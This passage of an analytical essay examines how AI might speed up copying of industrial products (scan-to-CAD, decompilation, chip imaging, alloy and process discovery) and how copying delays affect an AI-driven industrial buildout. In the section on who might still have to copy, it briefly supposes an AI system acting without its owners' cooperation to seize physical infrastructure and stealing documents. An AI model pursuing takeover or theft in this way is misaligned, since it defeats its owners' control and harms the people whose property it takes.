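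| CAD-Recode | Full sets | 91.4% | 71.1% | 54.7% | 21.5% |
| CADENA | Full sets | 96.1% | 88.2% | 73.7% | 0.7% |
| CADENA | Samples | 94.9% | 82.7% | 66.0% | 0.3% |
| CADFather | Samples | 98.0% | 86.2% | 70.5% | 0% |
| CADMAGEDDON | Samples | Over 99.9% | 93.3% | 81.8% | 0.7% |

The two teams' figures are not quite comparable, because they scored the systems differently. Kabisov and colleagues count a reconstruction with gaps in its surface as invalid and exclude it from their averages, while Pavlov and colleagues exclude only attempts that produce no shape. When the original itself has gaps, Kabisov and colleagues leave it out of the overlap figures, while Pavlov and colleagues estimate the overlap. These differences may partly explain why CADENA scored lower on the samples. Even so, progress between 2025 and late 2026 was fast. Systems now reconstruct the simple shapes well but still have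 difficulty with mechanical parts.

General-purpose AI models have improved just as quickly. On BenchCAD, a test that supplies four views of an industrial part, Claude Opus 4.7 reached an overlap of 27.9 per cent and the later Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 74.7 per cent. Sonnet 5.5 reached 96.3 per cent when it could also run Python code to measure and revise its work. CADMAGEDDON scored 99.1 per cent, but it worked from the full mesh.

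On 23 harder parts, CADMAGEDDON scored 0.93 out of 1 for about a dollar each, with up to five attempts per part. One of those parts had 51 holes, and the system reproduced at most two of them. By comparison, the Department of Defense's old cost guide allowed 16 hours for the production drawings of a small mechanical item, though those drawings contain more than the shape.

### Clean models and real scans

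These scores come from nearly ideal conditions. Pavlov and colleagues' test meshes all come from CAD models, so they have no noise, missing surfaces or wear. CADMAGEDDON also handles only one part at a time. Someone copying a worn gearbox would first have to take it apart, scan each piece and clean up the data.

Researchers have done fewer tests on real objects. *GenCAD-3D* (2025) recovered CAD programs from scans of physical parts, but only after researchers moved and scaled each scan to match the original program, which a copier would not have. *Aqua2CAD* (2026) reconstructed six objects from underwater video, including a pipe elbow and a branching pipe network. It recovered their main structure but left a false step in the elbow and closed off a hollow cylinder. The video did not show the undersides, so software had to guess their shape, and people had to correct the outlines and the grouping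 of surfaces. Pavlov and colleagues mention CADonatello, a 2026 system that divides noisy scans of several joined parts before rebuilding them. Such systems may eventually let a copier skip disassembly, but the evidence for single parts is much stronger.

### What a scan leaves out

Even a perfect scan of one shaft does not give its tolerances, so the copier still has to infer them from several examples. Scan-to-CAD software also tends to replace slightly uneven measurements with exact cylinders and planes. This helps if the unevenness comes from wear or scanning noise, but the software may also remove a slight taper that the designer deliberately gave a bearing seat.

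CT can distinguish steel from aluminium but can't show how a part was heat-treated, because hardened and unhardened steel of the same alloy absorb X-rays almost equally. Creuziger (2024) recalls helping to identify the materials of F-1 engines that had lain on the Atlantic floor since the Apollo flights. The work needed materials specialists at NIST, the US standards institute, even though the F-1 was already one of the best-documented engines in the world.

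Many different series of commands can also produce the same shape. One designer might cut a slot into a block, while another builds up the walls on either side. The parts are identical, so no one can tell from a scan which method the designer used. CADMAGEDDON's programs give each dimension as a plain number, with no record that two holes must stay the same distance apart because they fit the same pump. Someone copying the part can make it without knowing this, but may later change the design so that the pump no longer fits.

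### Turning machine code back into source code

Many products also contain firmware, the software stored in their chips. A copier who has the firmware and can buy the same chip may be able to run the firmware unchanged, much as the maker of the $12 phone seems to have installed MediaTek's standard software. But the copier needs readable source code to fix a fault, add a feature or switch to a different chip.

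A compiler turns source code into machine code, discarding the comments and most of the names and rearranging the instructions to run faster. Decompilers are programs that reconstruct an approximate version of the source from the machine code. According to the review *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (2026), the most common are Ghidra and IDA Pro, and LLM4Decompile was the first series of openly available language models trained for the job. Some language models translate the machine code directly, while others tidy up an ordinary decompiler's output.

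The usual tests are whether the recovered code compiles and whether it then behaves like the original. *Binary Decompilation LLM with Feedback-Driven Multi-Turn Refinement* (2026) calls these the re-compilation rate and the re-executability rate. When LLM4Decompile appeared in 2024, its developers reported that its re-executability rate was more than twice that of Ghidra or GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model.

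Passing a re-execution test shows only that the code works on the inputs the testers tried. Suppose a function averages a list of temperatures. The recovered version may give the right answer for every list in the test and still crash on an empty list, which the original handled safely. The same fault in an engine controller might appear only when a sensor fails.

A stricter test is to recompile the recovered code and compare it with the original machine code, byte for byte. If every byte matches, the two programs must behave identically on the same hardware. Hobbyists have used this standard to reconstruct the source code of old video games. But the test can reject correct code, because a different version of the compiler may produce different bytes from the same source. A match also does not recover the original names or the programmer's reasons.

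Exact matches have been difficult to get from language models. *Statistical Analysis of Executability and Program Equivalence in Decompilation* (2026) cites an earlier result for Meta's LLM Compiler, which translates between machine instructions and the intermediate form that compilers use. The model was accurate in 45 per cent of cases and produced an exact match in 14 per cent.

The broadest recent comparison is probably DecompileBench (2025). According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of the field, it tested twelve decompilers on 23,400 functions from 130 open-source projects. It found that code from the language models was easier to understand than code from conventional decompilers but was functionally correct about half as often. This is dangerous because programmers are more likely to trust code that reads well. *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (2026) identifies a similar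 problem in its title and criticises researchers for relying on a few narrow sets of test functions.

Newer systems compile the code they recover and use any error messages to revise it. Some also compare how the original and the copy behave on a wide range of inputs. But fixing compiler errors does not necessarily restore the original behaviour. *CODEFUSE-DEBENCH* (2026) therefore measures readability, recompilation and behaviour separately, on 640 compiled programs built from 240 small functions.

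Even a high success rate on single functions leaves a lot of work. If a model recovers 95 per cent of functions correctly, a controller with 2,000 functions will still have about 100 faulty ones, and the copier will not know which they are. The strongest models of late 2026 probably do better than the older models tested in most published comparisons, though this is inferred from their success at other programming work rather than measured directly.

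### Chip layouts under X-rays

Copying the chip itself is a different problem from recovering the software on it. An ordinary CT scanner can show how many separate chips are inside a package, as X-rays of Huang's MediaTek part did, but it cannot show their finest wiring. The spot from which its X-rays come is usually far larger than the wires on a modern chip, and voxels smaller than that spot produce only a blurred image. The traditional alternative is to grind the chip away layer by layer and photograph each layer with an electron microscope, which destroys the chip.

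Very bright X-rays from a synchrotron, a ring-shaped particle accelerator, can reveal much smaller details. In 2017 physicists at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland made a three-dimensional image of the wiring in a tiny pillar cut from an Intel processor, at a resolution of about 15 nanometres. By 2024 the institute had reached 4 nanometres.

The method is still too slow to image a whole chip. In 2019 the Swiss physicists and American colleagues imaged part of a flat chip without cutting a pillar out of it. They needed about 60 hours to image a circle 40 micrometres across at a resolution of roughly 19 nanometres. At that speed, one square centimetre would take more than 500 years. Brighter X-ray sources and faster detectors should reduce this time greatly, and someone copying a chip might not need the finest resolution everywhere. Engineers can already use the method to look for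 faults or unauthorised changes in a small area, especially if they have the original layout for comparison.

A complete image of a chip would show where the wires and transistors are, but the copier would still have to work out what the circuits do and find a factory that can print them. For the most advanced chips, that factory would need EUV machines.

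## How much of the copying delay AI could remove

If AI had let Soviet engineers produce the Tu-4's drawings ten times faster, they would have saved about nine months of a project that took nearly four years. Drawing is also the work that AI already does best. Software can now turn a clean scan of a single part into a design for about a dollar. Any larger saving would have to come from materials, manufacturing and testing, where the evidence that AI can save time is more mixed.

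### The arithmetic

Suppose a copying project has four phases that follow one another, taking times t₁ to t₄, and AI speeds them up by factors s₁ to s₄. The new delay is

T = t₁/s₁ + t₂/s₂ + t₃/s₃ + t₄/s₄.

AI can shorten the copying delay only by speeding up work on the critical path, the chain of tasks in which any hold-up delays the whole project. As the other phases shrink, the phase that AI speeds up least takes up a growing share of the remaining time.

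The Tu-4's history gives four rounded intervals to try this on. The table shows what happened and three imaginary cases, in months.

| Case | Order to drawings | Drawings to first aircraft | First aircraft to first flight | First flight to large-scale service | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As it happened | 10 | 10 | 3 | 24 | 47 |
| Drawings ten times faster | 1 | 10 | 3 | 24 | 38 |
| Everything before first flight ten times faster | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 24 | 26.3 |
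| Everything twice as fast | 5 | 5 | 1.5 | 12 | 23.5 |

Doubling the speed of the whole project would have saved more time than making everything before the first flight ten times faster. Even if the engineers could have drawn and built the first aircraft instantly, the air force would still have waited two years to get the bomber in large numbers.

These intervals only roughly match the four phases of copying. The first interval includes much of the materials analysis as well as the drawing. The last includes the equipment shortage and much of the production ramp-up, so AI would have to speed up factories as well as engineering to shorten it much.

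### When phases overlap

The formula overstates the saving when work goes on in parallel. Suppose drawing an airframe takes ten months and building it another ten, while other factories spend 18 months copying the equipment from samples. The aircraft is ready after 20 months. If the drawings take one month, the airframe is ready after 11, but the equipment still takes 18, so cutting nine months from the drawings finishes the aircraft only two months sooner.

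The Tu-4 was probably closer to this example than to the simple sum, because the equipment suppliers had samples to copy and finished last. Tupolev's bureau flew the Tu-70, the passenger version built partly from a real B-29, in November 1946, which was six months before the bomber flew, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The bureau could evidently fly a related aircraft sooner when it had American parts to use.

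The formula can also understate the saving, because engineers have to redesign after failed tests. If the last 24 months consisted of six rounds, each with one month of redesign and three of making and testing, a tenfold speed-up in redesign would save 5.4 months, on top of the nine saved on the original drawings.

Chip designers already face this problem. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) separates the time needed to produce a candidate design from the time needed to show that it is acceptable and to manufacture it. The software company Synopsys has reported producing checked design code as much as 50 times faster in one workflow, but Wang warns that this does not mean chips arrive 50 times sooner. AI can slow a project down if it produces more variants than the engineers and test software can check. In a 2024 industry survey that Wang cites, only 14 per cent of chip projects reported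 success with their first manufactured version, and a chip that fails may have to go through the factory again.

### Finding and matching materials

AI has made the search for new alloys much faster, at least on a computer. In *Autonomous Multi-objective Alloy Design through Simulation-guided Optimization*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe AutoMAT, a system they built to find a light, strong alloy. It used a language model and a titanium handbook to select a starting alloy within minutes, for less than a dollar. Software then varied the ingredients, simulated each mixture and kept the best.

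The researchers say AutoMAT did in under a week what would have taken about two years by hand. But the two-year estimate seems to be based on a person simulating all 43,000 possible mixtures at 100 a day. AutoMAT cut the list to 3,161 mixtures before evaluating those in detail, and a person with the same shortlist would have needed about 32 days at the same rate.

Making and testing the chosen alloys still took several weeks. The best one had a measured strength of 940 megapascals, 22 per cent more than the simulation had predicted. The error was favourable this time, but it shows why a copier could not skip the test.

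Such a search could help a copier replace an alloy that nobody will sell, but only if it looked for the right properties. AutoMAT judged alloys by density and room-temperature strength, while the Soviet substitute for Nimonic 80 had too little creep resistance. The copier would also need to work out how to process the alloy. *MATAI* (2025) describes a similar system that finds promising compositions in minutes to hours, but its developers have left process settings for later work.

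The Japanese materials institute NIMS has studied heat treatment using a superalloy developed for the discs that hold turbine blades. Its researchers heated a single sample in a furnace that was hotter at one end than the other, so different parts of the metal were treated at different temperatures. An automated microscope and a fine probe then measured the results at many points. *Automated High-Throughput System Developed to Generate Structural Materials Databases* (2025) reports that this produced several thousand records in 13 days, compared with about seven years and three months by conventional methods.

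That is a speed-up of about 200 times, but much of it comes from a cleverly designed furnace and automated measurement rather than from AI. The institute has not yet developed methods to collect the data on creep and high-temperature strength that makers of turbine blades need most.

A copier has to work backwards from a finished piece of metal to its recipe. Guru, Bohlen and colleagues (2026) tested whether software could do this in *Which alloy composition, what process parameters?*, and they name reverse engineering a competitor's material as one use. They had 107 samples of magnesium alloy that had been pushed through a press at known temperatures and speeds. Given the metal's structure and the press settings, their best method identified the right alloy 65 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for always guessing the most common alloy.

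The second test matters more, because a copier can usually identify the ingredients by chemical analysis. The software was given the alloy and had to work out the press settings. Using the metal's structure as well roughly halved the average error in temperature, from about 70 °C to between 35 and 38 °C. But the software identified the exact press speed in only 24 to 29 per cent of cases, little better than the 22.5 per cent it got from the alloy alone. It was also choosing among alloys and settings it had already seen, an advantage that someone copying an unfamiliar part would not have. Predictions this accurate would narrow the range of settings to try, but the copier would still need to run trials.

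### Laboratories that choose their own experiments

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses each experiment, robots carry it out, and the result guides the next choice. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed published tests of how much this reduces the number of experiments. The median reduction was sixfold, with a range from 1.3-fold to 100-fold.

Most of those tests compared the software with choosing experiments at random, which no competent engineer would do. Comparisons with people are rarer and show a smaller advantage. In a simulated search for the best temperature for making a material, human experts needed 13 or 14 trials and the software needed ten. In a harder problem with ten variables, 50 expert chemists did better for the first five experiments, but the software had overtaken them by the fifteenth and went on to find the best conditions,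 which none of the chemists did. This suggests that the software's advantage grows when a process has many settings to adjust, as most manufacturing processes do.

These figures count experiments and leave out the time each one takes, which robots can also reduce. Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, reports that the A-Lab in Berkeley, which makes and tests powders for uses such as batteries, runs experiments roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher. But a jammed rack or a spilled sample can still stop the robots until a student logs in to fix it. The laboratory also had to correct a prominent 2023 paper after outsiders questioned whether the materials it reported were new. Someone copying a product could check their results more easily, by comparing them with the original part.

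Metals have lagged behind. In October 2026, Texas A&M University's *Texas A&M to create AI-powered foundry for faster alloy discovery* (2026) announced a $2 million grant for what it calls the first automated university laboratory to use AI and robotics to develop and test metals. Laboratory speed is also a poor guide to how soon a material reaches production. According to *AI4X Roadmap* (2025), turning a new material into a commercial product typically takes 10 to 20 years. A copier should need much less time, because the original maker has already shown that the material works and is worth making.

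### Tuning a factory process

The best recent factory evidence comes from a machine that cuts silicon wafers into chips with a laser. An engineer usually needs two to four weeks to find good settings for a new kind of wafer. In *Automated Discovery of Laser Dicing Processes with Bayesian Optimization for Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Leeftink, Doll and colleagues (2025) instead used software to choose 11 settings, including the laser's power and focus, while a technician ran the machine and measured the results. To save wafers, the software relied on microscope inspections until it found promising settings, and only then used tests that broke the chips.

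On real production wafers this took 174 iterations and about three weeks, at least as long as an engineer might need. It also used four wafers, compared with two or three for an engineer. With the software's settings, the machine cut 3.25 wafers an hour, 8 per cent more than with the engineer's. After an engineer refined the software's settings, the rate rose to 4.03, which was 34 per cent more than with the engineer's original settings.

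So the software replaced most of the expert's labour but saved little or no calendar time. In the formula, the speed-up for this step would be about one. The saved labour could still help a copier with hundreds of processes to tune and only a few experts. The researchers think that reusing data from similar wafers might eventually cut the time from weeks to days.

Language models may need fewer trials. *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models* (2026) tested one on atomic layer deposition, a way of building up very thin films. For most processes, the model found good settings in 10 to 15 experiments, almost ten times fewer than an earlier optimisation program needed. Human researchers report about the same number when they map such a process, so the gain over a person is again small. The model also tended to stop slightly short of full coverage.

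AI does better when a computer can evaluate the result. Chipmakers use software to adjust the pattern on a mask so that it prints correctly, and process engineers write the rules for those adjustments. The language-model agent in *VPEvolve* (2026) wrote rules that left a smaller maximum error than seven other methods did on both chip layers tested. A commercial program evaluated each attempt, so the agent could learn from it without waiting for a factory to print a wafer.

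### Simulation in place of tests

Researchers are trying to replace some physical tests in the same way. Qualifying a 3D-printing process now takes months or years of adjustment and testing, according to *SURGE*, a programme page from the US defence research agency DARPA. The agency wants to predict the life of each printed part from data recorded while the machine makes it. Steiner (2025) reports that one team, at Texas A&M, hopes to cut the time needed to evaluate a part from 18 months to three days. Meeting that target would make evaluation about 180 times faster. Engineers at Auburn University will test another team's predictions by loading parts until they break, according to the University of Michigan (2025).

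Regulators accept calculations only when they have reason to trust them. A US rule for large aircraft, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Proof of structure*, allows structural analysis without tests only where experience has shown the method to be reliable for that kind of structure. This could help a copier whose product closely resembles a proven one, but the original maker usually owns the test results needed to calibrate the model.

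Established manufacturers still have to test, too. EASA's *Reliability of Composite Analysis*, a programme note from the European aviation regulator, says that certifying composite airframes still relies heavily on physical tests. An expert quoted in Aerospace America says that for many of the conditions a regulator asks about, predictions are not accurate enough to replace flight tests, and that nobody knows how large the error is.

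### Why the saving could be larger

Copiers have usually tried things one at a time, so running tests in parallel could save time. Suppose a copier has 50 possible heat treatments for a blade, and each needs a creep test of 1,000 hours. Testing them all would take almost six years with one rig, but six weeks with fifty. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes a laboratory that tested 30 catalysts in parallel in two hours. But somebody has to supply the fifty rigs, and a second round based on the first results would take another six weeks.

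AI could also make expert advice available in every workshop. Thousands of workers at Kazan had to learn new skills to build the Tu-4. A model can't pass on what its training data never contained, such as one company's private method for casting blades, but experiments can sometimes recover such knowledge. The laser-cutting software, for example, found good settings that contradicted the engineers' rules of thumb.

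Finally, software may detect more in a few samples than people do. King Lab's *Invisible Signatures* reports that a model at the University of Illinois could use a photograph of one square millimetre of a part's surface to identify which of 21 industrial 3D printers had made it, with 98 per cent accuracy. The surface therefore holds information about manufacture that an inspector would miss. But the researchers had trained the model on more than 9,000 parts from those same printers. A copier has no such collection from a rival's factory and would have to build one by making parts under many known settings.

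### What would still take time

Sceptics can reply that AI does not make a furnace heat metal faster or a supplier deliver a press sooner. Soviet engineers took about three years to get from the design of a blade-coating machine to the first working ones. AI could help a copier realise in the first week that it needs such a machine, and order it before the drawings are finished. Ordering early would stop the wait from delaying the project only if the rest of the work took at least as long as the delivery.

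Endurance tests are harder to avoid. Even if AI reduces the number of failed rounds, the final, successful test still has to run its full length unless the user accepts more risk.

Unwritten know-how may become less of an obstacle as robots get better at handling materials and record more of what they do. Much of it still resides with people. Early on, the A-Lab's researchers had to attach a fake finger to one machine so the robots could start it.

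None of this evidence measures the speed-up of a whole copying project, so any total is a guess. For something like the Tu-4, current tools might make the drawings ten times faster, the first aircraft twice as fast and the last two intervals one and a half times as fast, which would cut the 47 months to 24. An optimist might expect speed-ups of ten, five, three and four times for the same four intervals, which would cut the total to ten months. The last interval, from first flight to large-scale service, accounts for ten of the 14 months between these guesses, and it is the one with the least evidence.

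## Whether an AI-directed industrial buildout would need to copy anything

Most of an AI-directed industrial buildout would probably not involve copying. The companies that make today's machines already have the designs, process documents and experienced staff, so a gearbox maker that wanted ten times the output could build more production lines from its own records. Even if AI could cut the time to copy a bomber to ten months, a company that already had the drawings would waste those months by copying it. A builder without a design could license it, buy the finished machine, or hire or take over its maker.

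AI companies would have good reason to work with these manufacturers, which would have the factories that AI companies mostly lack but little of the expertise they could sell. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI, describes a scenario in which American AI systems tell workers in Germany how to build robots with existing German factories and machines.

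### What the growth estimates assume

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder of the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving calculates how fast an economy could grow if robots and AI did all the work. He uses the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He finds that output could double about once a year using only existing technology. If the economy reinvested only half its output, doubling would take 20 months.

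The technical version, *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, looks for the mix of industries that can expand fastest together. In simplified notation, that mix satisfies

x = Ax + Dx + gBx,

where x is the output of every industry, A is the goods they use up per unit of output, D is the replacement of worn-out equipment, B is the buildings and machines they need, and g is the growth rate. Whatever the industries do not use up or need for replacements becomes new capacity. After allowing for the cost of robots, harder mining and construction delays, Binder gets a g of 0.59 a year if factories run at emergency levels, which means doubling in 1.2 years.

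Binder calls each industry's purchases its recipe, but they don't include its production methods. For example, the tables show how much steel and machinery a bearing factory buys, but not how hot it heats the steel. The calculation therefore assumes that whoever runs each factory already knows how to make its products. Binder also assumes that the research needed to create the AI and robot workers is finished.

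Binder's treatment of trade contains a further hidden assumption. The first calculation ignores trade, so it treats imported machines as if American industry could make them. *The AI industrial explosion part 2* keeps trade at its present level but has domestic factories supply all the additional output. An American buildout would need more chipmaking machines than the country now imports, so domestic factories would have to make the extra ones, and the designs belong to the Dutch company ASML. Binder finds similar growth rates for other rich countries, but none of them makes everything either. The problem mostly disappears if the buildout spans a group of countries that trade freely with one another.

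Davidson and Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* also estimates a doubling time of about a year, using two rougher methods. The first notes that American manufacturers add value each year equal to about half the worth of their buildings and machines, which suggests a doubling time of two years. Better management by AI might cut that to a year or less. The second starts from a hypothetical $100,000 humanoid robot that does $240,000 worth of work a year and so pays for itself in five months. Including the cost of building new factories lengthens this to between one and two years, and cheap AI labour brings it back to about one. The essay later gives "a few years", so the estimate is loose.

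Davidson and Hadshar assume today's physical technology and plentiful AI labour. They expect existing factories to switch to making robots, which would speed up early growth. They do not discuss who would own the designs, but their figures come from companies that already know how to make their products.

### Who might still have to copy

A country cut off by export controls is the most likely to copy products. China, for example, is trying to build its own lithography machines. Forethought points out that no country makes every essential product, and that the United States would have to rediscover ASML's progress if it suddenly stopped trading. In an illustration from Forethought's essay, such a break initially cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level.

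Forethought thinks it is unrealistic to stop a rival country from getting chips, phones or robots to take apart. A lithography machine the size of a bus is easier to track. Export controls also do little harm to a country that has already replaced the restricted parts. SemiAnalysis' *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy* reports that the G1, a humanoid robot from the Chinese company Unitree, no longer contains any American components.

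A company might have to copy a part if its supplier refused to sell. The supplier might fear creating a competitor, or might be holding out for a better offer from another AI company. Such a refusal would usually be a dispute about price, so a rich buyer could offer the supplier a share of the profits or try to buy the whole company, though a government might block the purchase.

Lost documents could matter if old methods became useful again. In *The AI industrial explosion part 3*, Binder finds that American factories in 1947 used more workers and less machinery for the same output. Once robots make labour cheap, such factories are quicker to multiply. In his model, each of 97 industries uses the cheapest method from five different years between 1947 and 2017. Combined with other savings, such as removing offices for human staff, this shortens the doubling time of output to about five months.

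The old tables record what those factories bought, but they don't include drawings of the machines, and many of those drawings must be lost. Engineers could copy machines that survive in museums and old workshops. For simple equipment, though, designing a new machine that used the same proportions of labour and capital would probably be faster.

An AI system acting without its owners' cooperation might also lack designs. *The Industrial Explosion* mentions that many routes to an AI takeover involve control of new physical infrastructure, but it does not say how the AI would get the designs. A system already running factories would have their documents because its ordinary work would require them. A system without those documents would be more like a country under sanctions, but with no workshops or engineers of its own.

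### Other ways to get the product

Buying is usually the fastest option when someone is willing to sell, but the buyer can get only as much as the supplier can make. If every robot company tries to buy the same gearbox, its price rises long before suppliers increase production.

Substitution works best for materials and simple parts. Binder notes that an aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper one to carry the same current, but weighs half as much. Aluminium motors are about 1.3 times as large and heavy as copper ones, which most factories could accept.

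Chips are a harder case. In the comments on Binder's first calculation, a reader argued that the supply of advanced chips could be the main bottleneck. Binder answered that chip production needs only a small share of the economy's capital, so the economy could build extra capacity to make up for long lead times. This is a good answer if the difficulty is cost, but it does not help a country that can neither buy nor make the lithography machines. Another reader suggested chips with larger features, which do not need the most advanced machines. A country could probably make these sooner, but they would use more electricity for the same computing.

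Independent design, which the Germans used for the Panzerschreck, will become more attractive as AI gets better at engineering. The designer still has to test the product and make it reliably.

An AI system might be very good at stealing documents, which could save the time needed to draw and analyse the product. But Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that much specialised knowledge about chips passes from master to apprentice, among researchers who do not work at AI companies. A thief would also need to recruit some of those people. An honest AI company would need their help too, so it would have to deal with chipmakers however good its own engineering was.

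### What a delay costs

A copier that starts a time L late stays that far behind an otherwise identical leader. If output doubles every D, then once both are growing the leader's output is larger by a factor of

2^(L/D).

Doubling every year for two years gives a factor of four, which is also Binder's figure for a two-year head start. The table applies the formula to the Tu-4's actual delay and to the two guesses at how much AI might have shortened it.

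| Copying delay | Output doubles every 6 months | Every year | Every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months (optimistic guess) | 3.2 times | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 24 months (current tools) | 16 times | 4 times | 2 times |
| 47 months (as it happened) | 228 times | 15 times | 3.9 times |

The leader's advantage depends only on the ratio of the copying delay, L, to the doubling time, D, so faster copying does not guarantee a smaller gap. If AI cut the delay from 47 months to ten but also cut the doubling time from two years to three months, the leader's advantage would rise from about four times to about ten times. A copier with much weaker AI than the leader would do worse still, because the leader's growth would speed up more than the copying did.

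The doubling time is in dispute. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth*, an essay on how automation might affect poor countries, uses a long-run growth rate of about 18 per cent a year for a fully automated economy. At that rate, a copier two years behind the leader would have 72 per cent of its output.

### When the formula fails

The formula is wrong at the start of a buildout, before the economy has reached its fastest growth. Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machines to start doubling every year. Binder finds that energy production could not double in the first two years even if the economy reinvested everything it could, so a two-year head start would give less than a twofold lead in energy production, not a fourfold one. If the economy saves half its income and new capacity takes half a year to build, energy production doubles after 4.3 years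 and again 2.3 years later. Even during the second doubling, a two-year lead means only about 1.8 times as much energy production. The lead in machinery could be larger, because machinery output doubles within months.

If growth keeps accelerating, the leader's advantage widens. Forethought's essay on countries outgrowing each other uses a curve on which output would become infinite at a fixed date. Suppose that date is ten years away for the leader and twelve for a copier who starts two years late. The leader would have 1.4 times the copier's output after five years and three times after nine. Nothing can grow without limit, so the curve could describe only part of a real buildout.

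The two producers may also reinvest different amounts. In one of Binder's examples, a country that reinvests everything grows at a rate of 0.8 a year, and one that reinvests half grows at 0.4. If the country that reinvests everything started two years late, it would catch up two years after it began.

Finally, the formula assumes that the missing product delays everything else. A country that lacks only one component can build power stations, mines and factory halls while it works on the copy, then grow quickly once it has the component. But if nothing can run without the component and supplies are tiny, those facilities will sit idle. Economists call such a bottleneck a weak link, and Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue in *Past Automation and Future A.I* that weak links restrain explosive growth.

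Binder argues that if robots could do all but one task in 20, production could still grow about twentyfold before it ran short of workers, because people freed from the other 19 tasks could move to the last one. This argument works for labour, but not for equipment such as lithography machines, which spare workers cannot replace.

### Factories take time too

A copying delay matters less if the builder would have to wait for something else anyway. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate how quickly industry could expand if robots could suddenly do most manual work. They assume that people still run the factories and that robots do not yet help build more robots, so expansion could be faster than they estimate if AI were in charge.

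With plenty of money, a new robot factory would take six to nine months in China and two years or more in most Western countries. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Western companies could save time by converting car plants, which takes six to ten months. If construction started before the design was finished, a copier who needed ten months to work out a product could lose almost no time in a country where the factory took two years. In China, the same copying would probably delay the factory's opening.

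Whole industries have taken longer. The United States needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing, even with government money and the urgency of the Second World War.

Making ten million humanoid robots a year would require factory space equal to about 20 of Tesla's Texas plants. Denain and Rivière think 40,000 construction workers could build the factories, so labour is not an obvious obstacle. The tightest limit they find is the supply of one kind of part, the precision reducer.

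### Design knowledge and capacity in robot joints

A reducer is a gearbox that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. A humanoid robot needs 20 to 40 of them. Denain and Rivière divide the world's output of each type of reducer by the number in a typical robot.

| Type of reducer | World output a year | Number per robot | Robots a year if all went to humanoids |
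|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary | About 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal or RV | About 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave | About 12 million | About 12 | 1 million |

The limit of 500,000 is about 30 times the 16,000 humanoids built in 2025. Output had been doubling every six months, and at that pace it would reach the limit in two and a half years. Other machines also need reducers, so the real limit is lower. If the supply of reducers grew two and a half times, the next constraint would be torque sensors and precise position sensors, according to the report's cautious estimates of their supply.

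Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030. If demand surges, they think it could grow 10 to 30 times, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. They treat the shortage mainly as one of capacity, because reducers need tolerances of micrometres, not the nanometres of chipmaking, and do not need clean rooms.

Chinese firms can evidently make strain wave reducers, also called harmonic drives, well enough to sell them in large numbers. These gearboxes work by repeatedly bending a thin, flexible gear. The Chinese company Leaderdrive, founded in 2011, made just over 110,000 in 2020, according to its profile at the Shanghai Stock Exchange. Its later profile for the World Robot Conference gives a capacity of more than a million a year. Both figures are the company's own, and its claims can be generous. It puts its share of the Chinese market above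 60 per cent, while J.P. Morgan estimates 30 to 40 per cent, according to Humanoid Guide's *Leaderdrive harmonic reducers surge as humanoid demand lifts shares*. Leaderdrive began its 500,000-a-year workshop in 2018 and opened the new factory in late 2020, so even a company with its own design needed about two years to expand.

RV reducers, which carry the heavy loads near a robot's base, are different. *The Technical Gap in Chinese Robot Reducers*, an article in a robotics engineer's newsletter, reports that the Japanese company Nabtesco, whose predecessor began developing them in 1986, still has more than half the world market. The basic mechanism is not secret, and anyone can buy a reducer and take it apart. But each contains 20 to 30 precision parts, and the teeth of its main discs must be accurate to about 0.001 millimetres, compared with 0.01 for the flexible gear in a strain wave reducer.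 The article also attributes the gap to less uniform Chinese steel and to the skill of assemblers who judge by touch and sound whether the gears mesh properly.

A copier's measurements would not show how the maker achieves this accuracy. Harmonic Drive Systems, the Japanese pioneer of strain wave reducers, achieves it by repeatedly machining and measuring the parts, according to *Producing high-precision products through a process of processing and measurements*, an article from Japan's space agency, JAXA.

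What limits the production of RV reducers depends on who is expanding. Nabtesco has the process knowledge and mainly needs more machines, trained workers and steel. A Chinese competitor could build a factory faster but would still have to learn to make the reducers consistently. Nabtesco's patents are another obstacle, although those on its earliest designs must have expired. The newsletter says that a new RV reducer needs at least two to three years of use in the field to prove its service life and reliability. Nabtesco might need about as long to build another factory in Japan, so buyers might get additional reducers from either company at around the same time.

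Robot makers can also design around the shortage. *Humanoid Robots in 2026*, a patent analysis, reports that the American start-up Figure AI holds seven patents on cycloidal reducers. Another of its designs bends the robot forward at the hips instead of the waist, which removes a joint and its reducer. Patents do not prove that Figure can make reducers cheaply or in quantity. Denain and Rivière note that better software has often made up for simpler hardware, such as grippers in place of fingers. But if robot makers choose hands as complex as those on Tesla's Optimus, which have about 50 actuators each, the number of reducers per robot could triple. The extra reducers would be much smaller than those in other joints, and today's factories may not be equipped to make enough of them.
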